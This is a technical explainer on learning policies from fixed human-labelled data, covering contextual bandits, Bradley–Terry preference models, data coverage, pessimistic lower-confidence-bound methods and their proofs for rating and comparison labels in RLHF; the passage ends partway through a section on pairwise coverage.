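# Learning a policy from fixed human-labelled data: offline contextual bandits, reward uncertainty and pessimism

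## The problem of choosing a policy from fixed human labels

Learning a policy from fixed human-labelled data is a problem in statistics and machine learning. A learner has a finite record of situations, the actions taken in them, and human judgements of those actions, and it cannot collect more data. From this record it must produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that performs well in new situations. The problem arises in healthcare, driving and recommendation systems, where trying out new actions can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Its best-known instance today is training chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people prefer.

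### Contexts, actions and policies

Much of the theory uses the contextual bandit, a model of one-step decisions. A context x is drawn from a distribution ρ, a policy π picks an action a with probability π(a | x), and the action yields a reward r(x, a), which does not affect later contexts. For a chatbot, the context is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the data are labellers' judgements of answers.

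Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. The learner therefore gets one context, two actions and one judgement, but no reward for either answer. The reward is a hypothesis about what explains such judgements. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, state the usual assumption that a true reward function exists, that nobody can observe it directly, and that the policy that maximises it is the one people want.

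The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the actions in the data. In PRISM it is a mixture of language models; in hospital records it would be the doctors' habits. The learner cannot change this policy and often does not know it. Offline means that the data are fixed before learning starts and nobody can try or label a new action. Some papers use the word differently. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, for example, the learner chooses the contexts for which to obtain comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes offline RLHF, where the learner has only a previously collected preference dataset, from online RLHF, where it can gather more preferences as it learns.

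Theorists score the result by its suboptimality. The value of a policy is its average true reward over contexts from ρ, and the suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of the best policy minus its own:

suboptimality(π) = value(best policy) − value(π)

Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the good one is worth 1 more. A policy that gives the good answer 80% of the time has a suboptimality of 0.2. Analysts sometimes measure suboptimality against another fixed policy, called the comparator, instead of the best policy. The sample complexity is the number of labels n that a method needs to bring suboptimality below a chosen ε.

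This score does not measure the accuracy of the reward estimate. The estimate can be wrong for a hundred poor answers without lowering the score, as long as it still ranks all of them below the best one. But overestimating the reward of a single bad answer can be enough to ruin the policy.

### What labellers provide

The most direct label is a rating on an absolute scale. A learner can treat ratings as noisy measurements of the reward and average them. But Ji and colleagues cite behavioural studies in which personal opinion biases ratings away from the true score and a person's rating of the same item varies over time.

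A labeller can instead choose between two answers, as in the PRISM example. This removes the need for a scale, and it also removes the reward from view, since a choice only shows which answer came out ahead. To get back to rewards the learner needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everybody starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one answer a logistic function of the reward difference:

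P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)]))

When two answers have equal rewards, the labeller prefers each with probability 0.5. If one has a higher reward, the labeller prefers it with probability about 0.73 when the difference is 1 and about 0.95 when the difference is 3. So with a difference of 1, the model predicts that about 27 in every 100 labels will favour the worse answer.

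The formula depends only on differences in reward. If every answer to a prompt gains 10 points of reward, the probabilities of all choices stay the same, so comparisons can determine the gaps between answers to the same prompt but not the level of the reward, however many are collected. The gaps are enough for picking an answer to a prompt. But a learned reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show which prompt got the better answer, unless the analyst has made a further assumption that links the two scales.

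Labellers can also rank K answers at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected labels for its 2022 model InstructGPT. OpenAI sampled prompts from an existing collection, had existing models write K answers to each, and asked a labeller to rank them. The corresponding assumption about the labeller is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks a favourite from all K answers, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks a favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on. If three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability 0.67, the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, and the whole ranking is therefore correct with probability 0.49. With K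 = 2 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. OpenAI split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward model to those, so one ranking of four answers provided six comparisons.

### Fitting a reward, then a policy

The standard procedure has two steps. The learner first fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. For example, if 73 of 100 labellers prefer the first of two answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of the reward difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If only one labeller has compared the two, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows in favour of the preferred answer, so the MLE has no finite value. A finite estimate requires richer data or a limit on the reward.

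Real datasets rarely contain the same pair many times, so the estimate must generalize from one answer to another. The theory usually assumes a linear reward, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers that describes the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, φ is typically the model with its last layer removed. The values of d that Liu and colleagues list include 4,096 for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 12,288 for GPT-3. Fitting θ to pairwise choices is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Zhu and colleagues also cap the norm of θ, which keeps the estimate from growing without limit. They hold φ fixed, which they note is a simplification, since the InstructGPT developers could keep training the features along with the weights.

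In the second step the learner takes the fitted reward, r̂, and looks for a policy that scores well on it. The greedy policy does this literally. For each context it picks the action with the highest r̂, as if the estimate were exact. Developers of language models seldom go that far. They hold the policy near a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training, by subtracting a penalty for moving away from it:

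maximise  average of r̂(x, a) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. A larger η lets the new policy move further from the reference. The solution π(a | x) is proportional to π_ref(a | x) · exp(η r̂(x, a)). If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and r̂ scores one of them 1 higher, the new policy gives that answer 73% of the time with η = 1 and more than 99% with η = 5. If the reference policy gave the higher-scoring answer only 1% of the time, these figures would be about 3% and 60%. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated reward.

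For a language model, nobody can compute this solution directly, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model in small updates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, merges the two steps. It rearranges the formula for the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The normalising constant cancels, so the learner can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues stress that DPO still assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a single reward scale.

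Either way, the labels limit what the policy can learn. The danger is easy to see in the two-step version, where optimisation searches for actions with high estimated reward. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the estimate is wrong. Enough optimisation can raise the estimated reward while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Why a whole answer counts as one action

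A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so treating its whole answer as a single action needs some justification. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning in two ways. At the token level, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action influences the next state. At the completion level, the state is the prompt, the action is the full answer, and the problem is a contextual bandit.

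Treating a single reply as one action, rather than as a series of token choices, loses little. The reward model scores only finished answers, so no reward arrives along the way. The next state is just the old text plus one token, with no input from the outside world. The labels also fit this description, since the InstructGPT labellers ranked answers based on the current prompt alone.

The bandit mainly leaves out the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may look weak as an answer and still lead to a better exchange, but a one-step model cannot represent that later benefit. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models conversation as an MDP whose state is the full history. Its example is a sales or support dialogue in which the purchase or solved problem becomes known only after the customer's later messages. *SeeUPO* (2026) likewise notes that, with whole responses as actions,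 a single-turn task reduces to a contextual bandit, while a multi-turn task is a true MDP. The bandit is therefore a better model of a chatbot's reply than of an agent that works through a task over dozens of turns.

A human's judgement between two complete answers also does not show which sentence decided it. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) observes that a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses does not model preferences between partial ones, although the language model generates its answers piece by piece.

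The simplification also leaves a very large number of possible answers to choose from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no dataset will contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Which actions the data cover

How much the learner can find out depends on how the labels are spread across the possible answers. The example below uses invented numbers for one prompt with five possible answers and 1,000 ratings. For simplicity, it treats each answer's share of the ratings as the behaviour policy's probability of giving that answer.

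| Answer | Ratings | Share of the data | Ratio for a policy that always gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | 400 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| C | 80 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| D | 20 | 0.02 | 50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | unbounded |

The last column is the probability that a policy takes an action divided by that action's share of the data. Single-policy coverage requires only that this ratio be bounded for one good policy, normally the best one, and C* is the ratio's largest value for that policy. If A is the best answer, C* is 2, and the lack of data on D and E doesn't affect it. If D is best, C* is 50. If E is best, there is no finite C*, and ratings of the other four answers can't show that E is better unless some assumption links E to them.

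All-policy coverage is much more demanding, because the ratio must stay bounded for every candidate policy, including policies nobody would want to use. The table fails this test only because of E. Without E, the all-policy figure would be 50, whichever answer is best. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) organised its analysis around the weaker, single-policy condition because real datasets often lie somewhere between an expert's record and an even sweep of all actions. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that C* reaches its minimum of 1 when the data are an expert's record. The behaviour policy is then already the best policy, and the learner could simply copy it.

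The learner cannot calculate C* from the table alone, because C* depends on which answer is best, and the learner doesn't know that. C* also depends on the comparator. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has ratios of 1 and 1.25, so its coefficient is 1.25, lower than that of either answer alone. A theorist can therefore measure a method against a policy that is slightly worse than the best but better covered by the data.

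With many prompts, we calculate the same ratio for each one and take the largest. The ratio now depends on the mix of prompts as well as the mix of answers. If a type of prompt makes up 10% of use but 1% of the data, and the best answer appears in half of that 1%, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.005, or 20.

Comparisons complicate the counting, because each label concerns a pair of answers. After a thousand comparisons of A with B and a thousand of C with D, the learner still cannot tell whether A is better than C. Features shared across answers can make it possible to infer this, and they are necessary for language models because almost every possible answer has a count of zero. Coverage then depends on how the features differ within the labelled pairs. Zhu and colleagues summarise the data in a matrix built from these differences. The labels provide no information about a direction in feature space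 along which the pairs never differ. For instance, if the two answers in every pair were equally long, the learner could not tell whether people like long answers.

### Doubt about the reward and disagreement among labels

Thin coverage leaves the learner unsure of an action's average reward. This uncertainty is different from disagreement among labellers, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose again that 73 of 100 people prefer the first of two answers. The standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 labels and the same split, it would be about 0.4 points, and the learner would know the reward difference quite precisely. Collecting more labels would not reduce the disagreement, because 27% would still favour the second answer.

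Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge that more data can supply, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data themselves. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model treats the reward function as deterministic, so all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Disagreement among labels is aleatoric and comes entirely from the random draw that turns a reward difference into a label. This is a modelling choice, and the paper notes an alternative in which the reward itself is random, with more noise for some answers than for others.

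More labels reduce uncertainty only about the actions that receive them. If the behaviour policy in the table collected another 1,000 ratings, about 500 would be for A, about 20 for D and none for E.

The 27% may also arise because each labeller wavers and would choose the second answer about one time in four, or because 73% of people always prefer the first answer and 27% always prefer the second. Both cases give the same counts and the same fitted reward, but in the second case the reward doesn't describe any actual labeller. Telling the two apart requires repeated labels from the same people, or some information about who gave which label.

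Several public datasets collect more than one label per comparison, which makes disagreement between labellers visible. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and trains on soft labels, which record the share of labellers who preferred each answer. Training on the majority verdict would give a 73–27 split the same label as a unanimous vote.

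*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish pairs on which all annotators agree from pairs on which they split evenly. This seems too strong as a general claim, because with many labels per pair, unanimity drives the fitted reward difference up and an even split keeps it near zero. The claim is more plausible when each pair has a single label. A related claim holds even with unlimited data, since a fitted difference of zero can mean either that everybody finds the two answers equally good or that half the labellers strongly prefer one and half the other.

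The distinction matters for pessimistic methods, which choose the policy with the highest lower bound on reward. That bound accounts for uncertainty about the average reward. If 10,000 people split evenly over two answers that the data covers well, little of this uncertainty remains, so a pessimistic method lowers its reward estimates only slightly, however strongly people disagree. A developer who wants to avoid answers that divide people needs a different objective.

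## Proofs for numerical labels

The simplest proofs are for numerical labels, such as ratings, which the learner can average. Suppose every label is a number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the action's true reward r(x, a).

### How errors in the reward become losses

Write V(π) for the true value of a policy and V̂(π) for the value that the learner calculates from its estimated rewards. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the learned one. Adding and subtracting both estimated values gives an identity with three terms:

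V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The left side is the suboptimality. The first bracket is how much the learner undervalues the best policy. The middle bracket is the best policy's estimated value minus that of the policy the learner picked, and it is at most zero if the learner picked the policy with the highest estimate. The last bracket is how much the learner overvalues the policy it picked. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for problems with many steps. They call the first bracket intrinsic uncertainty and the last one spurious correlation.

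The first and last brackets look alike, but they behave differently. The best policy does not depend on the data. If each reward estimate is right on average, the first bracket therefore averages zero over all the datasets the learner might have received. The learned policy does depend on the data, and the greedy rule picks it because its estimate is high. Since the first bracket averages zero and the middle one is never positive,

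average suboptimality ≤ average overestimate of the chosen policy

Suboptimality can't be negative, so the average overestimate can't be negative either, and it must be positive if the greedy rule ever picks a worse policy. Each estimate was unbiased before the choice, so the choice introduced the bias. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, call it the "optimizer's curse", a name they credit to Smith and Winkler (2006).

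The bias can be large. Suppose fifty actions each have a true mean of 0 and one label, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, so the labels can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The highest of the fifty estimates will be about 2.25 on average. This overestimate does no harm if all the actions are equally good, but it becomes harmful when the data also contain a better action whose estimate is accurate.

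### A worked example

Suppose one action has 1,000 labels and a true mean of 0.7. Fifty other actions each have a true mean of 0.4 and a single label, which is either 0 or 1. About twenty of them will have a label of 1, and so an estimated reward of 1. The greedy rule picks one of these and loses 0.3. It avoids this mistake only if all fifty labels are 0, which has a probability of about 8 in a trillion. In the identity above, the first bracket is close to 0, the middle one is about 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the last is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

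The lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimate before comparing them. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = sqrt( log(2M/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where N(a) is the number of labels for action a, M is the number of actions, and δ is the probability of error that the learner will accept. With M = 51 and δ = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Action | Labels | True mean | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
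|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled action | 1,000 | 0.7 | about 0.70 | 0.06 | about 0.64 |
| One of the fifty, label 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.95 | −0.95 |
| One of the fifty, label 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.95 | −1.95 |

LCB picks the well-labelled action. For one of the others to be chosen instead, it would need at least 30 labels, all equal to 1. The drawback of this caution is that if one of the fifty actions really had a mean of 0.9, LCB would still not choose it, because a single label can't distinguish it from the rest.

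Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data isn't always enough to make the greedy rule work, using a problem with n labels and n³ actions. In one version, the best action receives 91% of the labels and always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives either 0.525 or 0 with equal probability. Almost all of the other actions in the data appear only once, so some of them almost certainly have a label of 0.525. The greedy rule picks one of these, which has an expected reward about 0.24 lower than the best action's, whether the dataset has 500 labels or 5 million. The construction depends on the number of actions growing with the data. With a fixed set of actions that all keep receiving labels, the greedy rule would eventually find the best one, but a chatbot has far too many possible answers for that.

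### Why the lower bounds work

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The mean of N independent labels between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by b or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nb²). Setting this bound equal to δ/M and solving for b gives the penalty above. Each of the M estimates then differs from its true mean by more than its penalty with probability at most δ/M, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ.

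Now suppose that all the estimates are within their penalties of the truth. Let a* be the best action and â the one that LCB picks. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*)
= [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)
≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)
≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The first line holds because the estimate for a* is within its penalty of the truth. The third line holds because LCB picked the action with the highest lower bound. The last line holds because the lower bound for â is valid. So the loss is at most 2b(a*). With many contexts, the learner applies the same rule in each one, and averaging gives

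suboptimality(π̂) ≤ 2 × average over contexts of b(x, π*(x))

This bound contains only the penalties for the best policy's actions. In the worked example, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.12, and the actual loss is zero. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many-step problems. Their proof works for any penalty that bounds the estimation error with a stated probability, so extending the method to a new class of reward functions mostly requires finding a valid penalty for that class.

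Subtracting the penalty makes the last of the three brackets zero or negative, but it increases the first because the learner now undervalues the best policy, by as much as 2b(a*). This is worthwhile when the data cover the best policy well.

The greedy rule has a weaker guarantee. Under the same assumption, its loss is at most b(a*) + b(â), and b(â) can be large. In the example this bound is 2.01, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. If every action in a context has the same number of labels, the penalties are equal and the two rules make the same choice.

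Buckman and colleagues state the asymmetry for any decision-maker who optimises an estimate instead of the true objective. The loss is guaranteed to be small if at least one good option is not badly undervalued and no option is badly overvalued. They multiply the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1. Their guarantee includes (1 + α) times the uncertainty about a good policy and (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty about any policy, so full pessimism (α = 1) removes the second term. They note that the best α generally lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the worked example, a sixth of the full penalty would be enough to pick the right action.

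These are worst-case guarantees, and a greedy policy can do much better than its guarantee. Buckman and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies, few good ones, and too little data to be sure about most policies, so some bad policy will probably look excellent by chance. This is an argument about typical problems, not a theorem.

The proof also works with any other action in place of a*. Suppose the best action has a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, while the second best has a reward of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.05. The learned policy is guaranteed to lose at most 1 relative to the best action, which is too loose a bound to be useful. It is also guaranteed to lose at most 0.10 relative to the second best, so it earns at least 0.75. The learner doesn't need to know which comparison gives the better guarantee, because both hold for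 the same policy.

### How many labels this requires

To turn the penalties into a sample size, we need to know how many labels the best actions receive. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that a row of the data contains context x and action a. By the definition of C*, the best action in context x has μ(x, π*(x)) ≥ ρ(x)/C*, so it receives at least nρ(x)/C* of the n labels on average. The actual number is at least half of this with high probability, unless the average itself is very small. With S contexts and L = log(2SM/δ), the penalty therefore satisfies

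b(x, π*(x)) ≤ sqrt( C*·L / (nρ(x)) )

Averaging over contexts means multiplying by ρ(x) and adding up, which gives sqrt(C*L/n) times the sum of sqrt(ρ(x)). That sum is largest when all contexts are equally common, and then it equals √S. The result is

suboptimality(π̂) ≤ 2·sqrt( S·C*·L / n )

Another, smaller term, of order C*·S/n up to logarithmic factors, accounts for contexts so rare that the data may contain few or no labels for the best action.

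With 100 contexts, 10 actions per context, C* = 2 and δ = 0.05, setting the main term to 0.1 gives about 850,000 labels. Halving the target loss multiplies this by four. The number of actions matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Ten million actions per context instead of ten would raise the figure to about two million. The number of contexts, S, multiplies the logarithm, so the number of labels grows at least in proportion to it. A chatbot's prompts rarely repeat exactly, so S can be larger than n, and the bound is then useless unless the learner can generalize between prompts.

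C* can also make a dataset look worse than it is, because it is the largest ratio over all contexts. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, prove a finer bound that sums over contexts, with each contributing in proportion to ρ(x)/sqrt(μ(x, π*(x))). Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts. For 99 of them, the best answer to each makes up 1% of the data, and for the last one it makes up one row in a million. That last prompt raises C* to 10,000, although it accounts for only 1% of use. The finer bound is about 50 times smaller than the one based on C*, which means about 2,500 times fewer labels are needed for the same guarantee. It applies only once the dataset is large enough to contain several labels for the rare answer.

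### Data from a near-expert

When the data come from an expert, C* = 1 and the bound above shrinks like sqrt(S/n). This seems too slow. A learner that copied the expert would go wrong only in contexts missing from the data, and its loss would shrink like S/n. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that LCB can match this. For at least two contexts, and apart from constants and logarithms, they prove the bound

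suboptimality(π̂) ≲ sqrt( S(C* − 1) / n ) + S/n

and show that no method can improve on it in general. With 100 contexts and a million labels, the formula gives about 0.010 when C* = 2, 0.0011 when C* = 1.01 and 0.0001 when C* = 1. The cruder formula, sqrt(SC*/n), would still give 0.01 at C* = 1. LCB gets the faster rate without knowing C* or being told that the data came from an expert.

The proof separates two kinds of context. In the first kind, the best action has at least ten times as much data as all the others combined. Its penalty is so much smaller than theirs that LCB almost always picks it, however small the difference in reward. The worked example is of this kind, with penalties of 0.06 and 1.95. In the second kind, other actions have a substantial share of the data, and the earlier argument applies. The best actions make up at least 1/C* of the dataset, so the others make up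 at most 1 − 1/C*. A short calculation shows that contexts of the second kind therefore have a total probability of at most 10(C* − 1), which gives the bound its factor C* − 1.

Near-expert data might seem to make the rewards unnecessary, since the learner could just take the most frequent action in each context. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this can fail permanently. With C* = 1.2, there are problems in which this rule keeps losing at least 0.2 in the limit of unlimited data. The expert's occasional mistakes may all fall in the same few contexts, where the wrong action is then the most frequent one. LCB can correct these mistakes because it uses the rewards. (With a single context, LCB isn't always the best rule.)

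The sharper bound establishes a rate, but its constants are far too large to be practical. To prove it, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of sqrt(2000·log(2SM/δ)/N). With 100 contexts, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a context-action pair exceeds the entire range of rewards until that pair has about 21,000 labels. Anyone implementing LCB would use a much smaller penalty, and this proof would no longer apply.

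### Linear rewards

A linear reward, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, lets the learner generalize to new prompts and answers, because each label provides some information about the d weights in θ, and so about every action with related features. The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The uncertainty depends on the matrix

Λ = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ

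where φᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th labelled action and λ is a small positive number. Apart from λ and a factor of n, this is the (uncentred) covariance of the features in the data. It is large in the directions in which the labels provide a lot of information.

The error in the estimated reward of an action with features φ is ⟨θ̂ − θ, φ⟩. Inserting Λ^(1/2) and its inverse, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

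|⟨θ̂ − θ, φ⟩| = |⟨Λ^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ), Λ^(−1/2)φ⟩| ≤ ‖Λ^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ)‖ · sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The first factor is the same for every action, and with high probability it is below some number β. The second depends only on the features, so the learner can compute it for any answer, labelled or not. Jin and colleagues use the product β·sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the penalty. If every context-action pair had its own feature, the penalty would reduce to β/sqrt(N + λ), which is essentially the one from the worked example.

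Suppose, for example, that answers have two features, λ = 1, and 900 labels are for answers with features (1, 0) and 100 for answers with features (0, 1). The penalties for these two types of answer are 0.033β and 0.10β. An unlabelled answer with features (0.6, 0.8) gets a penalty of 0.082β. If all 1,000 labels had been for the first type, the unlabelled answer's penalty would be 0.80β, and further labels of that type would hardly reduce it.

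This penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. If the weights have a normal prior and the labels have normal noise with variance 1, then φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is the variance that remains in the action's reward after the learner has seen the data. Jin and colleagues also show that, when this variance is small, it is about twice the information that one more label for the action would provide about the weights.

The proof for LCB carries over, so the suboptimality is at most 2β times the average of sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over the best policy's actions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, even logarithmically, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step covers all feature vectors at once. That makes it much more suitable for language models, but it assumes the reward is linear in the features. If it isn't, part of the error will remain as more labels shrink the penalty, so the lower bounds will eventually be too high.

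The bound depends on the dimension d instead of the number of contexts, but a large d can also require many labels. In a bandit, β grows like √d. For many-step problems, Jin and colleagues need a factor of d because their estimates of later rewards depend on the same data, and they reduce it to √d by using separate data for each step. If the data cover the best policy's features well, the average of sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is at most of order sqrt(d/n), so the bound is of order d/√n. With LLaMA's 4,096 features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 0.1 only at about 1.7 billion labels. Fewer labels are needed if the best policy's features vary in only a few directions. With 50 such directions, the same calculation gives about 20 million. Jin and colleagues also extend the method to kernels, which measure similarity between actions without a fixed list of features. In that version,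 the largest amount of information that n labels could provide replaces d.

### The shape of the confidence set

Jin and colleagues apply their penalty to each context separately, in effect using the worst plausible weights for each prompt, which may differ from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues instead use a single confidence set of plausible weights θ. They value each policy by its average reward under whichever θ in the set is worst for that policy, then choose the policy with the highest value. If the set contains the true weights, this value never exceeds the policy's true average reward, and the last bracket of the identity is again at most zero.

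Using one θ for all contexts lets uncertainties cancel. Suppose two prompts are equally common and their best answers have opposite features, v and −v. Any error in θ that makes one answer look better makes the other look worse by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is known exactly even though neither answer's reward is. Penalizing each context separately would count the uncertainty twice. However, Li and colleagues' approach requires the learner to know how common each prompt will be in use, while Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds for any mix of prompts.

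The set can also have different shapes. After rescaling by the feature covariance, the usual choice is a ball around the estimated weights. Li and colleagues recommend a box, which limits the error in each coordinate separately. Let w be the best policy's average feature vector after dividing by the square root of the covariance. The two bounds are, apart from constants and logarithms,

ball: sqrt(d/n) · ‖w‖₂
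box: sqrt(1/n) · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Since ‖w‖₁ is never more than √d times ‖w‖₂, the box has the better bound or an equally good one. With d = 100 and all of w in one coordinate, its bound is 10 times smaller, which means 100 times fewer labels. With w spread evenly over the coordinates, the two bounds are equal. In simulations with 100 features, Li and colleagues found that the rule based on the ball did not take advantage of the easier case. When every context and action has its own feature, the box gives the LCB algorithm.

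The advantage of the box depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the features leaves the learning problem unchanged but can change ‖w‖₁ by a factor of up to √d. It isn't obvious which axes to use for the features inside a language model. Li and colleagues suggest learning a good rotation from the data first, but leave this to future work.

### Neural networks

*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) extends LCB to trained features with an algorithm called NeuraLCB. It predicts rewards with a neural network and replaces φ with the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights. This gradient measures how the prediction would change if the weights moved slightly. If the labelled actions have gradients similar to that of the action being evaluated, the data constrain its predicted reward well and the penalty is small.

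Their bound is of order κ·sqrt(d̃/n), where κ limits the ratio of the best policy's action probabilities to the behaviour policy's, much like C*, and d̃ is an effective dimension that can be far smaller than the number of weights. The behaviour policy may change in response to earlier data, which the proofs for LCB above don't allow. The main restriction is that the network must be extremely wide, and its width must grow polynomially with the number of labels. Such a network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model with its gradients as features, so the theorem remains close to the linear case.

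Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also tested the algorithm, with up to 10,000 labels on artificial problems and up to 15,000 on four standard datasets, including the MNIST handwritten digits. NeuraLCB had a much lower loss than a greedy network on the standard datasets, but the two were about equal on one artificial problem. The networks were only 20 or 100 units wide, far narrower than the theorem requires. The researchers also replaced Λ with its diagonal to save computation and chose β by trying six values. The results therefore support a tuned penalty more than the one in the proof.

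The data were also unusually favourable. The behaviour policy took the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so its C* was at most about 1.1. Pessimism should do best on such data, since bad actions have few labels. Copying the data should also do well, but none of the five methods that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues used for comparison was trained to do so.

### Estimates that rely less on a reward model

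Importance weighting is another way to estimate a policy's value, and it needs no reward model. The learner multiplies each label by the new policy's probability of the action, divided by the behaviour policy's probability, and averages the results. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, each label for that action counts double. The estimate is right on average if the learner knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and the data cover every action that the new policy takes. It becomes very noisy when the ratios are large, as they often are for long answers. Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches by adding an importance-weighted average of a reward model's errors on the labelled actions to the model's prediction. They are accurate in large samples if either the reward model or the probabilities are correct. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues point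 to work from 2021 that used such estimates to evaluate policies on data collected by an adaptive learner. Neither method removes the winner's curse. In the worked example, one of the fifty rare actions makes up 1/1,050 of the data, so its single label of 1 gets a weight of 1,050. The average over 1,050 rows is 1, the same estimated value as before, and a learner that picks the highest estimate still loses 0.3.

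## Proofs for comparison labels

The proofs for comparisons have much the same structure as those for ratings, but coverage is a property of pairs, and the number of labels needed also depends on how lopsided the choices are. Zhu and colleagues proved the basic results for linear rewards.

### Coverage by pairs

For comparison i, let zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, aᵢ′) be the difference between the features of the two answers. With a linear reward, the probability of each label depends on the weights θ only through ⟨θ, zᵢ⟩. The matrix that summarises the data therefore contains feature differences instead of features:

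Σ = (1/n)·(z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)

A feature that describes only the prompt, such as its difficulty, cancels from every zᵢ. The learner doesn't need its weight, because the feature adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to the prompt.

The simplest case has one prompt and a separate feature for each answer. Σ is then a graph Laplacian, a matrix that records the number of comparisons between each pair of answers. Uncertainty in this graph behaves like electrical resistance, with N comparisons of a pair acting as a resistor of size 1/N. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C. The resistance between A and C is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, twice that of 100 direct comparisons, so the penalty for their reward difference is √2 times as large. With only one comparison of B with C, the resistance is 1.01, and more comparisons of A with B barely reduce it. If no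 chain of comparisons connects A to C, the resistance is infinite.

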